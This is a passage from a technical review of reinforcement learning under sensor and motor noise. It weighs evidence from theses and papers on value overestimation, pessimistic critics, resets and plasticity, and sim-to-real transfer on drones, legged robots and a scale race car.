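A smaller experiment isolates the effect of noise more clearly. The robot moves along a line towards an obstacle that covers its goal, and has to get close without touching it. Its movements are exact in one version and have Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 in the other. PPO explores by adding its own noise to the chosen action, and Andersson and Doherty fixed the standard deviation of this noise, σ_π, at either 1 or 0.1. The choice made little difference to how fast PPO learned when movements were exact, but when they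 were noisy, PPO learned much more slowly with σ_π = 0.1.

A simplified calculation gives a likely reason. Let μ be the action that the policy intends and a the action after exploration. Suppose the result of the action, compared with the average, is

A = k(a − μ) + ξ

where k is the benefit of increasing the action slightly and ξ is random variation from the environment, with standard deviation s. A basic policy-gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, estimates k by averaging A(a − μ)/σ_π² over many attempts. Each attempt gives k on average, with a variance of

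2k² + s²/σ_π²

If the environment is deterministic, s is zero and the exploration noise has no effect on the variance. If the environment is noisy, reducing σ_π from 1 to 0.1 makes the second term 100 times larger. When that term dominates, the learner needs about 100 times as many attempts to get an equally good estimate. PPO also rescales and clips its updates, so the exact factor will differ.

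A robot near an obstacle therefore has to explore less to stop hitting things by accident, but exploring less makes it harder to tell which small adjustments are better. The calculation involves no critic and no overestimated value. In the experiment, Andersson and Doherty also switched off generalised advantage estimation, a part of PPO that can introduce bias through its value estimates. So noise can slow learning considerably even without maximisation bias.

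### Claims of overestimation in varied traffic

Four more bachelor's theses from Delft tested cars in unfamiliar traffic, on unfamiliar roads or with altered controls. Like Rodić's thesis, they are small projects with limited computing time. They changed the driving conditions instead of raising random noise step by step, but two of them draw conclusions about overestimation.

Toadere (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of DQN and QR-DQN in Traffic Simulation*, compared DQN with quantile regression DQN (QR-DQN). For each action, QR-DQN learns 50 values that describe the range of possible returns from worst to best. Toadere also tested a cautious version that ranks actions by the average of the lowest 10% or 40% of these values.

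Choosing a route by its worst outcomes differs from correcting an overestimate, as the bridge example shows. With a 1% chance of falling at each step, the bridge is worth about 0.81 on average and the detour 0.80, so a robot that knows these averages takes the bridge. But it falls in about 10% of attempts, so the worst tenth of its outcomes are almost all falls. A robot that considers only the worst tenth of each route's outcomes takes the detour. It gives up about 0.01 on average to avoid the falls, even though none of the values were wrong.

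Each learner trained for 50,000 steps on a three-lane road in highway-env. Toadere then tested it for 1,000 episodes in each of five settings. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision, averaged over five training runs.

| Test setting | DQN | QR-DQN | Lowest 40% | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lanes, as in training | 20.4 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| Four lanes | 20.8 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
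| Six lanes | 20.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Aggressive drivers | 24.5 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 13.0 |
| Denser traffic | 81.4 | 86.8 | 83.9 | 84.6 |

The cautious versions had fewer collisions than ordinary QR-DQN in most settings. With aggressive drivers, using the lowest 10% roughly halved the collision rate, so about half of QR-DQN's collisions there were avoidable. In denser traffic, every method crashed in more than 80% of episodes, so it is unclear how many of those crashes a better policy could have prevented.

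Toadere attributes DQN's weaker results to overestimation but did not compare DQN's Q-values with its actual returns. QR-DQN's advantage in some settings does not establish that cause. QR-DQN also picks the next action with the highest estimated average return when it computes its targets, so it keeps the maximum that causes the bias. The discount factor of 0.8 also limits the effect, since a bias of b at every step adds up to 4b, compared with 99b at γ = 0.99.

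Zwetsloot (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of DQN and QR-DQN under domain randomization*, used the same simulator to test whether varied training makes a car safer. The default traffic has seven vehicles per lane. Some cars trained with eight or nine vehicles per lane, then drove in traffic with five to ten. After this harder training, QR-DQN crashed in an average of 1.6 of 10 test drives, compared with 3.8 after training in default traffic. DQN's average fell from 4.8 to 3.0.

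Varying four properties of the traffic at once had little effect. QR-DQN averaged 2.2 crashes with the variation and 2.4 without it, while DQN averaged 3.8 with it and 3.4 without. These averages come from five training runs with ten test drives each, and their standard errors range from about 0.7 to 1.7 crashes. Even the largest improvement, from 3.8 to 1.6, is less than two standard errors. Zwetsloot recorded crashes, episode lengths and rewards, but did not test whether either method overestimated its returns.

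Bayram (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, recorded Q-values and reports signs of overestimation. The thesis compares a DQN trained under fixed conditions with one trained under domain randomisation. In CarRacing, a simple top-down racing game, Bayram changed the track and background colours between episodes. In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, Bayram varied the strength of the acceleration and steering, and how far the car could stray from its lane before the episode ended.

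In CARLA, the car trained with variation had higher Q-values than the other car for almost 300,000 of the 500,000 training steps, yet it earned lower returns for nearly all of that period. Bayram concludes that the car trained with variation overestimated its returns. That is possible, but the two measures are not directly comparable, because Q-values normally discount later rewards and an episode's total reward does not.

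Take a car that earns 0.5 per step and drives for 400 steps, and another that earns 1 per step but leaves its lane after 100 steps. Their total rewards are 200 and 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, their correct values at the start are

0.5 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 49 and 1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 63

The car with the lower total reward has the higher Q-value, even though both values are correct. A fair test would compare each car's Q-values with its own discounted returns from the same states and actions.

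Bayram also had only one training run per version, and neither car in CARLA had clearly finished learning. The variation stayed fixed within each episode, unlike noise that changes at every step. The later driving tests are just as uncertain. In CarRacing, the car trained with variation averaged 786 points over ten episodes and the car trained without it averaged 839, but the scores varied so much that the difference could easily be chance. In CARLA, the car trained with variation had more consistent scores but a lower average. Bayram counts the consistency as a gain in robustness, but consistently poor driving would also produce consistent scores.

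Another thesis titled *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Ortal, 2023) tested SAC in CARLA with two settings for how randomly the car should act. The car with the more random setting did better on one unfamiliar map and worse on the map used for training. Each setting had one training run, which ended before the car had finished learning. Ortal plotted both critics' value estimates during training but did not compare them with the discounted returns, so the plots do not show whether the estimates were too high.

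### Performance and value errors across the studies

The table shows what each study varied and measured. "Estimates only" means the researcher recorded Q-values but did not compare them with matching discounted returns. None of these studies measured both performance and value error.

| Study | Simulator and method | What the researchers varied | Training runs | Performance measured | Value error measured |
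|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | MetaDrive; CPO and others | Lidar noise at several levels | 4 | Return, safety cost | No |
| Rodić | highway-env; PPO | Observation noise, σ from 0 to 0.5 | 5 | Return | No |
| Rosano and colleagues | Habitat; DD-PPO | Three levels of position and motor noise | Not stated | Success, SPL | No |
| Andersson and Doherty | Obstacle avoidance; PPO | Fixed or moving obstacles; motion noise off or on | 5 in the main test | Return, hard collisions | No |
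| Toadere | highway-env; DQN, QR-DQN | Lanes, driver behaviour, traffic density | 5 | Return, collisions | No |
| Zwetsloot | highway-env; DQN, QR-DQN | Traffic in training and testing | 5 | Reward per step, crashes | No |
| Bayram | CarRacing, CARLA; DQN | Colours, vehicle controls, lane limits | 1 | Return | Estimates only |
| Ortal | CARLA; SAC | Randomness of the policy, maps | 1 | Return | Estimates only |

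## Whether correcting value errors makes agents less sensitive to noise

Experiments that change the critic test more directly whether value errors make a robot more sensitive to noise. If they do, a learner with smaller value errors should lose less performance under the same noise.

### Three predictions

If value errors drive brittleness, three things should follow:

1. The errors grow as the noise in training rises.
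2. At a given noise level, learners with larger errors perform worse.
3. Reducing the errors restores performance, and restores more of it at higher noise.

Döring and colleagues' bandit experiment fits the first prediction, since Q-learning overestimated the value of the noisy side more as its noise increased. But larger errors do harm only if they change which action looks best.

The second prediction can come true even when value errors did not cause the robot to fail. The error is the estimated value minus the return the robot obtains, so anything that lowers the return increases the error. If a critic predicts a return of 60 and a blurred sensor makes the robot fall and obtain only 10, the error is 50, even though the sensor caused the fall.

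The third prediction allows the strongest test, because researchers can change the errors deliberately. Let G(σ) be the corrected learner's mean return minus the ordinary learner's, with both trained and tested at noise level σ. Subtracting one learner's brittleness from the other's cancels the unknown best returns J* and leaves

reduction in brittleness = G(σ) − G(0)

A correction that adds 100 points at every noise level therefore improves the algorithm but does not make the agent less sensitive to noise. In Mountain Car, Maxmin Q-learning's advantage did grow with reward noise, though Lan and colleagues did not measure value errors there.

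### Soft actor-critic with noisy readings and motors

Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for a growing advantage of this kind by training SAC on three simulated robot tasks from the standard DeepMind Control suite: walker-run (running on two legs), quadruped-run and humanoid-walk. The policy received readings of the robot's body instead of camera images. They added Gaussian noise either to every reading, up to σ = 0.05, or to every motor command, up to σ = 0.3. They used five random seeds per setting and trained each run for one million steps.

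They also set the *replay ratio*, the number of network updates per environment step, to 1, 4 or 8. A higher ratio reuses stored experience more often, which can speed up learning but may also make the networks fit the noise in that experience. The main comparisons use the ratio that worked best for each method.

Ordinary SAC was compared with three modified versions. The first used *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size for each input and so limits how far an update for one state can raise the estimated value of another. The second used *periodic resets*, which restarted the policy, the critics and the optimiser's running statistics from scratch every 200,000 steps but kept the stored experience. The third used both.

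Both methods aim to preserve *plasticity*, a network's ability to keep learning as its data change. A network can adapt so closely to early experience that it later responds only weakly to new experience. To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp gave the critic a short practice task. For each input, they took the critic's current prediction, added the sine of a random angle, and trained the critic towards the result for a fixed number of updates. Then

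plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

The critic's error starts at 0.5, the average squared offset. If the critic reduces it to 0.1, its plasticity is 0.8, and if it makes no progress, its plasticity is 0. An older version of the probe by Lyle and colleagues centred all the targets on the critic's average prediction, so a critic whose predictions varied widely started with a larger error. This made scores from different stages of training hard to compare.

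### Runaway values on one robot but not another

Even mild observation noise greatly reduced ordinary SAC's scores on quadruped-run and humanoid-walk. Action noise caused a clear drop only at higher levels.

To look for value errors, Bordne and Biedenkapp recorded the largest Q-value in each training batch, using a replay ratio of 4. On quadruped-run with observation noise of σ = 0.05, ordinary SAC's Q-values diverged and training did not recover. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted rewards can total at most 100. SAC's bonus for random actions can raise the Q-values somewhat, but growth far beyond this limit must be an error.

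This fits the first prediction, but the error looks more like value divergence than ordinary maximisation bias. SAC already applies the usual correction for maximisation bias, using the smaller of two critics' values in its targets, and the values still grew out of control.

Humanoid-walk is harder to reconcile with the second prediction. Its scores also fell, but Bordne and Biedenkapp saw no comparable overestimation, so a large loss under noise does not require runaway value estimates. Smaller errors are still possible, because the largest Q-value in a batch is only recognizable as an error when it exceeds what any policy could earn. For example, if a humanoid falls almost immediately and earns a discounted return of 5, an estimate of 40 is far too high but still below the maximum possible return of 100.

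The Q-value curves have two other weaknesses. Each curve is an average of five runs, so one run with very large values could dominate it. The curves also come from runs with a replay ratio of 4, whereas the main scores come from the best ratio for each method.

### How much performance the corrections restored

Layer normalisation, resets and the two combined all improved final scores on the two harder tasks but not on walker-run. The gains were largest on quadruped-run. On humanoid-walk, all four versions had similar final scores once observation noise reached σ = 0.05.

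When Bordne and Biedenkapp combined the three tasks, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise. Resets also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow as that noise increased.

The researchers rescaled the scores in these combined results separately at each noise level, which makes the third prediction harder to test. Suppose that SAC with resets earns 800 without noise and 300 with it, while ordinary SAC earns 700 and 200. If random behaviour earns 0 and resets give the best score, ordinary SAC's rescaled score falls from 0.88 to 0.67. The advantage of resets appears to grow, but G is 100 in both cases, so brittleness is the same. Likewise, if noise lowers the best score, a constant advantage in rescaled scores, as under action noise, is a shrinking advantage in points. Rescaling can also make tiny differences look large when every method does little better than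 chance.

The evidence that resets reduced brittleness is therefore strongest on quadruped-run, where ordinary SAC's performance fell quickly as observation noise rose and the gains in unscaled scores were largest.

Layer normalisation is a more direct test of the cause, because Bordne and Biedenkapp found that it mainly prevented runaway values while still allowing some loss of plasticity. If runaway values had caused most of the damage, layer normalisation alone should have repaired most of it. But its combined score fell further behind that of resets as observation noise rose, and adding it to resets gave worse results than resets alone at every level of observation noise.

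Loss of plasticity does not explain all the results either. On quadruped-run, most runs that failed to beat random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noise made this more common. But on humanoid-walk, many runs failed under high noise after losing only a little plasticity. On walker-run, observation noise increased average plasticity, and runs with higher plasticity scored slightly lower. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept these learners from settling too early on simple behaviour.

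The two explanations also overlap, because runaway values could lower the plasticity score by themselves. If a critic's values have grown to 100,000, learning an offset no larger than 1 requires a precision of one part in 100,000. Bordne and Biedenkapp treat value divergence as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss.

### What a reset changes besides the values

A reset erases the critic's wrong values, but it also erases the policy that learned from them. The new policy tries different actions and collects different experience, so better exploration may explain any improvement in performance.

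A reset also changes how much the early data count. At step u, each training batch draws at random from the u experiences stored so far. By step T, the number of times that training has used an experience from step t is roughly proportional to

1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/T ≈ ln(T/t)

After a million steps, this is about 4.6 for an experience from step 10,000 and 0.69 for one from step 500,000, so the networks have used the earlier experience almost seven times as often. Zero-mean noise averages out best when all samples count equally, so this imbalance gives chance events early in training too much influence. Networks that are restarted from scratch at step 800,000 use all the experience stored by then equally often.

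Bordne and Biedenkapp proposed that overfitting to early, noisy experience is one reason noise in training does so much damage. If so, high replay ratios should have made SAC more sensitive to noise, but they generally did not. The researchers conclude that preventing runaway values matters more for SAC than preventing this kind of overfitting.

Changing only the critic's loss function is a narrower intervention than a reset. A *categorical* critic predicts a probability for each of many value ranges instead of a single number. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a comparison by Farebrother and colleagues on Atari games, in which categorical critics outperformed ordinary ones only when the games had action noise. This result matches the third prediction. Farebrother and colleagues attribute it to less overfitting to noisy targets. Such overfitting is a value error, but it need not be an overestimate.

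### Mistaking luck for skill

Values can also be too low, and correcting them upwards can make a learner more sensitive to noise. *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) studies robots that learn first from stored data and then from their own experience. Its critic uses *n-step targets*, which add up n observed rewards before relying on another estimate. Rewards then affect the values of earlier actions sooner, but so do any mistakes that followed those actions in the stored data. If a robot steps correctly onto the bridge and then wanders off the edge, the first step gets too low a value.

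Their remedy is to train the critic on an *upper expectile* of the targets instead of the mean. Targets above the estimate m have weight τ and targets below it have weight 1 − τ, so m settles where

τ E[(X − m)⁺] = (1 − τ) E[(m − X)⁺]

Here X is the target, and ⁺ sets negative differences to zero. At τ = 0.5, m is the mean. A higher τ moves m towards the best outcomes in the data.

This works well when movement is deterministic, because the same first action can then lead to different results only if the later actions differ. The best result therefore shows what a better policy could achieve. When movement is noisy, the best result may only be due to luck.

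On the wet bridge, where the agent has a 5% chance of falling at each step, about 60% of attempts return 0.90 and the rest return about −0.05 on average. The detour always returns 0.80, so its estimated value is 0.80 at any τ. The table shows what a critic would learn from complete crossings.

| τ | Estimated value of the bridge | Route with the higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | Detour |
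| 0.8 | 0.76 | Detour |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | Bridge |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | Bridge |

At τ = 0.9, the robot chooses a bridge worth 0.52 instead of a detour worth 0.80. More data would not correct this mistake, because the critic's estimates already minimize its loss function.

Ghanem and Ghogho prove limits on this error. Let s be the standard deviation of the target when the bootstrapped value is correct, and μ the average loss from later mistakes in the stored data. One update then introduces a bias between −μ and −μ + κs, where

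κ = (2τ − 1) / (2(1 − τ))

The factor κ is 1.5 at τ = 0.8, 9 at τ = 0.95 and 49 at τ = 0.99. The possible overestimation grows with noise, in line with the first prediction, and much faster when τ is high. Some upward correction is safe if the stored data contain many mistakes, because μ is then large, but if they contain none, any τ above 0.5 can cause overestimation in a noisy task.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that manipulates three cubes, with Gaussian noise of σ = 0, 0.05 or 0.25 added to its commands. The noise was present in the stored data, in further training and in the final test. Each run consisted of a million updates on stored data followed by a million steps of new experience, with four random seeds per setting. Every method averaged the values of ten critics.

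The upper expectile with τ = 0.8 had the highest success rate at every noise level. At σ = 0.25, it succeeded in 59.0% of attempts, compared with 48.4% for ordinary n-step targets and 5.4% for Long-Horizon Q-learning. Long-Horizon Q-learning penalises the critic when a stored sequence turns out better than the value of its first action, so a sequence that did well by luck can also push that value up.

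Ghanem and Ghogho then made the targets more pessimistic by subtracting half the standard deviation of the ten critics' values. Combining this penalty with τ = 0.95 raised the success rate at σ = 0.25 to 89.3%. The default setting's shortfall of about 30 percentage points was therefore avoidable, although with only four seeds, the best of eight combinations may look slightly better than it is.

This result is consistent with the third prediction if τ = 0.95 inflated the values and the penalty lowered them. But the researchers did not compare the values with returns in this test. They also varied the penalty only at the highest noise level, so the results do not show whether its benefit grows with noise. The penalty measures disagreement between critics, which may be small when all ten have learned from the same lucky outcomes. It may instead have helped by steering the arm away from actions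 with little data.

### Allowing for worse motors

Pessimism can also apply to the robot's surroundings. In *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2026) value each action under the worst outcome probabilities within a set distance of those in training. They call this method *robust Q-learning*.

They tested it on a pendulum that a motor must swing up and keep upright. The controller can push left, push right or do nothing, and each push goes in the wrong direction with probability p. Training used p₀ = 0.10. The robust method allows for any p that satisfies

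(p − p₀)² / [p₀(1 − p₀)] ≤ δ

With δ = 0.25, this covers every reversal probability up to 0.25.

All the controllers began with the same 150,000 steps of Double DQN training. Mandal and colleagues then trained them for another 90,000 steps with either Double DQN or one of two robust versions, still at p₀ = 0.10. They tested the controllers from ten training runs on 100 episodes each.

When reversals were rarer than in training, the methods differed little. The robust versions' advantage grew as the reversal probability p rose from 0.10 to 0.25. At 0.25, they scored 129 and 125 points more than Double DQN (95% confidence intervals 95 to 164 and 86 to 165). A motionless pendulum hanging straight down loses about 9.9 points per step, so 129 points is what it would lose in about 13 of an episode's 200 steps. Mandal and colleagues also used reversal probabilities above 0.25 as a stress test, but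 they draw no conclusion about the robust versions' advantage outside the range the method allows for.

Double DQN's extra loss at p = 0.25 was avoidable, but maximisation bias need not have caused it. Double DQN could have learned the correct values for p = 0.10 and still chosen badly at p = 0.25. The robust versions are trained towards values that are too low for the training conditions. They did better under heavier noise because their training allowed for it, and estimating the training returns more accurately would not have had the same effect. The experiment does not test whether value errors grow with training noise, because that noise stayed fixed.

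### When pessimism hurts

Training a robot to handle worse noise can reduce its performance when the noise stays the same. Mandal and colleagues showed this in a small grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. During training, the robot moved in an unintended direction on 10% of steps. The robust method learned to stay further from the cliff, which helped when these errors became more common. But ordinary Q-learning had a higher expected return when the error rate stayed near 10%. The researchers calculated each policy's expected return exactly, so luck in the test episodes did not affect the comparison.

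Pessimism about the critic's estimates can backfire too. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, start with the smallest of several critics' values and subtract a further penalty when the critics disagree:

target = r + γ(Q_min − α · standard deviation of the critics' values)

The experiments varied the strength of the penalty, α, but not the noise. With α = 0.2, the penalty raised TD3's average score on Ant, a four-legged robot, from about 3,800 to 6,400. SAC's score on the same robot fell from 6,300 to 4,500 at α = 0.2 and to 3,600 at α = 1. TD3's score on the one-legged Hopper fell from 3,500 to 2,600 at α = 1. A stronger penalty is therefore not always better, although not every difference is reliable because scores varied widely between the five runs in some settings.

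Soffair and Katz also measured how much the critics disagreed when learning from stored data, and found less disagreement when the penalty was used. Lower disagreement does not establish that the values became more accurate, because critics can agree on a wrong value.

A fixed penalty is also unlikely to suit every robot. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, compared estimated and actual discounted returns in ten runs each of two SAC variants. The bias in the estimates differed between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds on the same task. A penalty that removes the bias in one run can therefore make the values too low in another. Cetin and Celiktutan note that learners that take the smaller of two critics' values seem to explore less effectively for this reason.

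Cetin and Celiktutan instead adjust the penalty during training. It rises when the targets are higher on average than the critic's predictions for stored actions, and falls when they are lower. This works only if those predictions are right on average, which they acknowledge may not hold in deep networks. Noise could worsen this problem, because a run of lucky rewards can raise the predictions and the targets together.

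### Other causes of the same decline

Observation noise hides the true state, which makes some loss unavoidable and value errors harder to interpret. Two positions on the bridge may produce the same reading but have values of 0.90 and 0.10. If they are equally likely, the best estimate for that reading is 0.50, which is wrong by 0.40 either way. A critic can therefore have large errors for individual states without any average bias, and no correction to its training targets can supply the missing information.

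Hidden state cannot explain the whole effect of noise, because action noise leaves the readings exact. At the highest level of action noise, Bordne and Biedenkapp saw a relationship between plasticity and performance similar to the one under observation noise, and they conclude that randomness itself interferes with learning. The two kinds of noise are hard to compare directly, though, because a σ of 0.05 applied to every reading may be trivial for a fast-moving joint but serious for a reading that normally changes by only 0.1.

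Poor exploration can ruin performance even if the critic is accurate. A humanoid that never learns to stand collects almost no experience of walking. Its critic may correctly predict low returns for everything the robot does, in which case correcting value errors would not help. Some of Bordne and Biedenkapp's humanoid runs failed even without noise, so noise was not the only cause of failure.

Limited exploration can also cause value errors. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite work by Hussing and colleagues, who traced early value divergence to the small range of actions a robot has tried at the start of training. The critic has to estimate the values of untried actions without data to correct its estimates. If noise makes the robot fall early in every attempt, it may narrow the robot's experience and so make divergence more likely. Value errors would then be an intermediate step between noise and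 poor performance, and better exploration might remove both the errors and the drop in performance.

PPO collapsed when Glossop and colleagues trained it on cart-pole with observation noise. Because PPO does not take a maximum over Q-values, this suggests that the maximum is not necessary for collapse, but it is not evidence against value errors in general as a cause. To measure how much the maximum adds, researchers would have to train PPO and a Q-learning method on the same task at the same noise levels and compare each method's value estimates with its returns.

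A simulator also allows a more direct test. Researchers could return the robot to a stored state, have it take a chosen action, and let the current policy continue under the same noise. The average return over many repetitions is the correct value of that action, computed without bootstrapping or taking a maximum. They could then train the policy on these values while keeping the network, noise and exploration method the same. If the third prediction is right, the advantage over ordinary training should grow with σ.

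This test requires many simulated steps. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 10, estimating one value to within a standard error of 1 takes 100 repetitions. With γ = 0.99, each repetition needs about 460 steps before the remaining rewards count for less than 1% of their full value, so a single target would take about 46,000 steps. A physical robot could not run this test exactly even with unlimited time, because nobody can return it to precisely the same state.

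## What happens when simulated policies run on physical robots

A policy running on a physical robot encounters errors that random noise does not represent. A camera may point slightly too low, the robot may fail to detect a pedestrian, or a floor may be more slippery than it was in simulation. These errors make up much of the sim-to-real gap. They can last for a whole drive, whereas most of the noise in the simulated tests changed at every step.

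### Errors that do not average out

Suppose every reading of a robot's position contains a constant offset b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the robot stands still and averages n readings, its typical error is

√( b² + σ²/n )

If the constant offset b and the noise's standard deviation σ are both 10 centimetres, the root-mean-square error is 14.1 centimetres for one reading, 11.2 for the average of four and 10.05 for the average of a hundred. A policy with memory can therefore reduce the random error by averaging readings, but not the offset. Training with zero-mean noise doesn't prepare the policy for an offset either, because the training readings are right on average. A simulator can include the offset by drawing a new one for each episode and keeping it fixed throughout.

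Delay also produces errors in one direction. If a drone flies at 2 metres per second towards a pedestrian who walks towards it at 1.5, the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres each second, so readings that arrive 0.1 seconds late always place the pedestrian 35 centimetres too far away. A missed detection removes the pedestrian from the readings. Slow motors and friction that differs from the simulation's leave the readings correct but change what a command achieves.

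In an early test of constant input error, Tow, Shirazi and colleagues trained a DQN on the original images of the Atari game Breakout (*A Robustness Analysis of Deep Q Networks*). Adding 0.1 to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its play to chance level. The ball and paddle remain visible in the slightly brighter picture, so a better policy could have avoided most of this loss.

The team then pointed a cheap webcam at a screen showing the game. They trained a second DQN on images degraded with blur, random black and white dots, and a brightness shift of up to 0.25 in either direction. The table gives the average score over 30 games.

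| Images in the test | Trained on original images | Trained on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 284.4 | 29.6 |
| Degraded | 1.0 | 29.4 |
| Webcam | 2.5 | 10.7 |

Random play scores 1.7 and a professional games tester 31.8. Training on degraded images raised the score in the webcam test by about 8 points but cut the score on original images by nine-tenths. Tow and colleagues emphasise that the DQN trained on degraded images kept 36% of its score through the webcam, while the other kept about 1%. Those percentages make the benefit look larger than it is, because the DQN trained on degraded images started from a much lower score.

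A two-armed robot called Baxter later played the game by pressing keys, and its performance matched the webcam test. The game paused until Baxter pressed a key, so delay could not affect the score. During training, the researchers also tracked the average of the highest Q-values and found that a DQN could still learn new tactics after this average levelled off. Steady value estimates therefore do not mean the policy has stopped changing.

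### Training with realistic faults

*NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) measured how much each of several faults harms a policy that steers a robot to a goal through a crowded space. The policy receives distances to fixed obstacles in 144 directions, the robot's own motion, and the position, velocity and size of up to five moving obstacles. It outputs a velocity command.

Xu and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 1,024 simulated drones at once. The first stage had no faults. A second stage fine-tuned the policy with five of them, at sizes that the researchers took mostly from measurements and estimates:

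- Gaussian noise on the inputs
- missed detections, with each moving obstacle vanishing from the input with probability 0.3
- inputs that arrive up to 0.1 seconds late
- commands that take effect up to 0.04 seconds late
- a motor controller that responds up to 40% more strongly or weakly than normal

The test area was a 40-metre square with 300 to 400 fixed obstacles. Half of the scenes also had 60 to 100 obstacles that moved at up to 1.5 metres per second and often changed direction. Each score comes from 10,000 trials.

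To measure each fault's effect separately, Xu and colleagues tested a policy from the clean first stage among moving obstacles. Missed detections lowered its success rate by more than 5% at every obstacle density, and each of the other faults lowered it by about 1–3%. All five together lowered it by over 10%, and by over 15% in the densest scenes. The separate losses add up to roughly 9–17%, so the faults may not make each other much worse.

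Input noise, the subject of most earlier simulated tests, therefore caused only a small part of the failures. It had a larger effect on how smoothly the robot moved. Of the five faults, it caused the biggest rise in *control effort*, which measures how much the velocity changes between commands. With all five faults, control effort was about 2.5 times its level in clean conditions.

Whether fine-tuning helped depended on the network. One version used a transformer that receives the last two seconds of motion as five samples, while the other used a convolutional network that receives data only from the current moment. The table shows the success rates with all the faults present, averaged over the three obstacle densities.

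| Network | Training | Fixed obstacles only | With moving obstacles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Clean | 99.7% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Transformer | Clean, then faults | 99.9% | 88.3% | 94.1% |
| Convolutional | Clean | 99.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional | Clean, then faults | 68.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |

Memory helps a policy cope with missed detections. If each sample misses an obstacle independently with probability 0.3, all five samples miss it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), compared with 30% for the convolutional policy. But memory could help less outside the simulator, because real failures can last across samples. For example, a pillar may hide a pedestrian for the full two seconds.

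After training without faults, the transformer moved more smoothly than the convolutional network but, despite its memory, succeeded less often among moving obstacles. It succeeded more often than the convolutional network only after training with the faults. In the densest scenes, that training raised its success rate from 76.5% to 84.0%, so at least 7.5 points of the loss in success rate were avoidable.

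The convolutional policy's decline is stranger, because almost all of it came in scenes without moving obstacles. The other scenes add moving obstacles to the same fixed ones, so they should be harder. Training with missed detections may have taught the policy to stop or wander when it detects nothing, because without memory it cannot distinguish an empty space from one with an undetected pedestrian. This could lower its success rate, since a trial counts as a success only if the robot reaches the goal in time. Xu and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also do not say how many times they trained each network, so one bad training run could account for part of the decline.

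The way the researchers introduced the faults also affected the results. Fine-tuning in stages, with more obstacles at each stage, gave an overall success rate about 10% higher than fine-tuning without stages. The last two of the five stages slightly reduced performance during fine-tuning, so the final version leaves them out.

### A second simulator and two physical robots

Xu and colleagues next moved the transformer policy to Gazebo, a simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot parameters. It succeeded in 99–100% of trials among fixed obstacles, and in 94%, 85% and 81% at the three densities of moving obstacles. These rates are close to those in the original simulator, and with only 100 trials per setting, the differences could be due to chance.

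NavRL, an older policy from the same group, scored only 68%, 65% and 50% among moving obstacles in Gazebo. This comparison does not isolate the benefit of training with faults, because the newer policy also has a different network and better training settings. Isolating that benefit would have required testing the clean-trained transformer in Gazebo too.

In the physical trials, the same policy controlled a quadcopter and a four-legged Unitree robot without further tuning. The robots avoided pedestrians, mapped unfamiliar spaces and followed inspection routes. Xu and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, with videos and maps but no success rate. The rise from 90.5% to 94.1% was measured in simulation, so the size of any gain on a physical robot is unknown.

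The physical robots also had a safety shield, which checked whether each command would lead to a collision before it reached the motors. If so, the shield substituted the closest velocity that avoided a collision, or stopped the robot if it could find none. A drive without a collision is therefore a success for the policy and shield together. Xu and colleagues report that the shield can leave a robot stationary in a dense crowd, and that the policy may struggle in gaps with less than 10 to 20 centimetres of clearance on each side.

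### Steering lag and friction on a race car

Lap times in racing give a clearer measure of the gap between simulation and physical robots. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained PPO policies for a 1/8-scale car on a track 17 metres long and 1 metre wide. They fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of expert driving. A motion-capture system measured the car's position during the physical laps, so the trials tested control but not perception.

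Their simulator includes the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels:

dδ/dt = (δ_ref − δ) / T

Here δ is the steering angle, δ_ref the commanded angle and T the time constant. After a sudden command, the wheels complete 63% of the turn in time T and 95% in 3T. If T were 0.1 seconds, a car at 3 metres per second would travel 30 centimetres before the wheels had completed 63% of the turn, which could put it over the edge of a track 1 metre wide.

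Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy with this lag and a similar lag in wheel speed, and another with neither. Each policy then drove the physical car for 20 laps. The policy trained with both lags compensated for this one by starting to steer earlier, and it averaged 5.77 seconds per lap. The other reacted late and averaged 6.79 seconds, although it strayed outside the track slightly less.

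For comparison, an expert who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championship averaged 5.94 seconds per lap, and a conventional controller that plans ahead with the same model of the car averaged 5.80. Lap-to-lap variation could explain the learned policy's 0.04-second lead over the controller, but not its larger lead over the expert. The expert may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the surface was more slippery than the usual carpet.

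The type of command a policy issued also affected how it performed on the physical car. One policy set the wheel speed directly, while another set how quickly the wheel speed should change. The two reached similar returns in the simulator, but on the physical car, the policy with direct speed control often left the track by more than 20 centimetres and could not complete ten laps without crashing. Accurate predictions of the simulated returns could not have revealed this problem.

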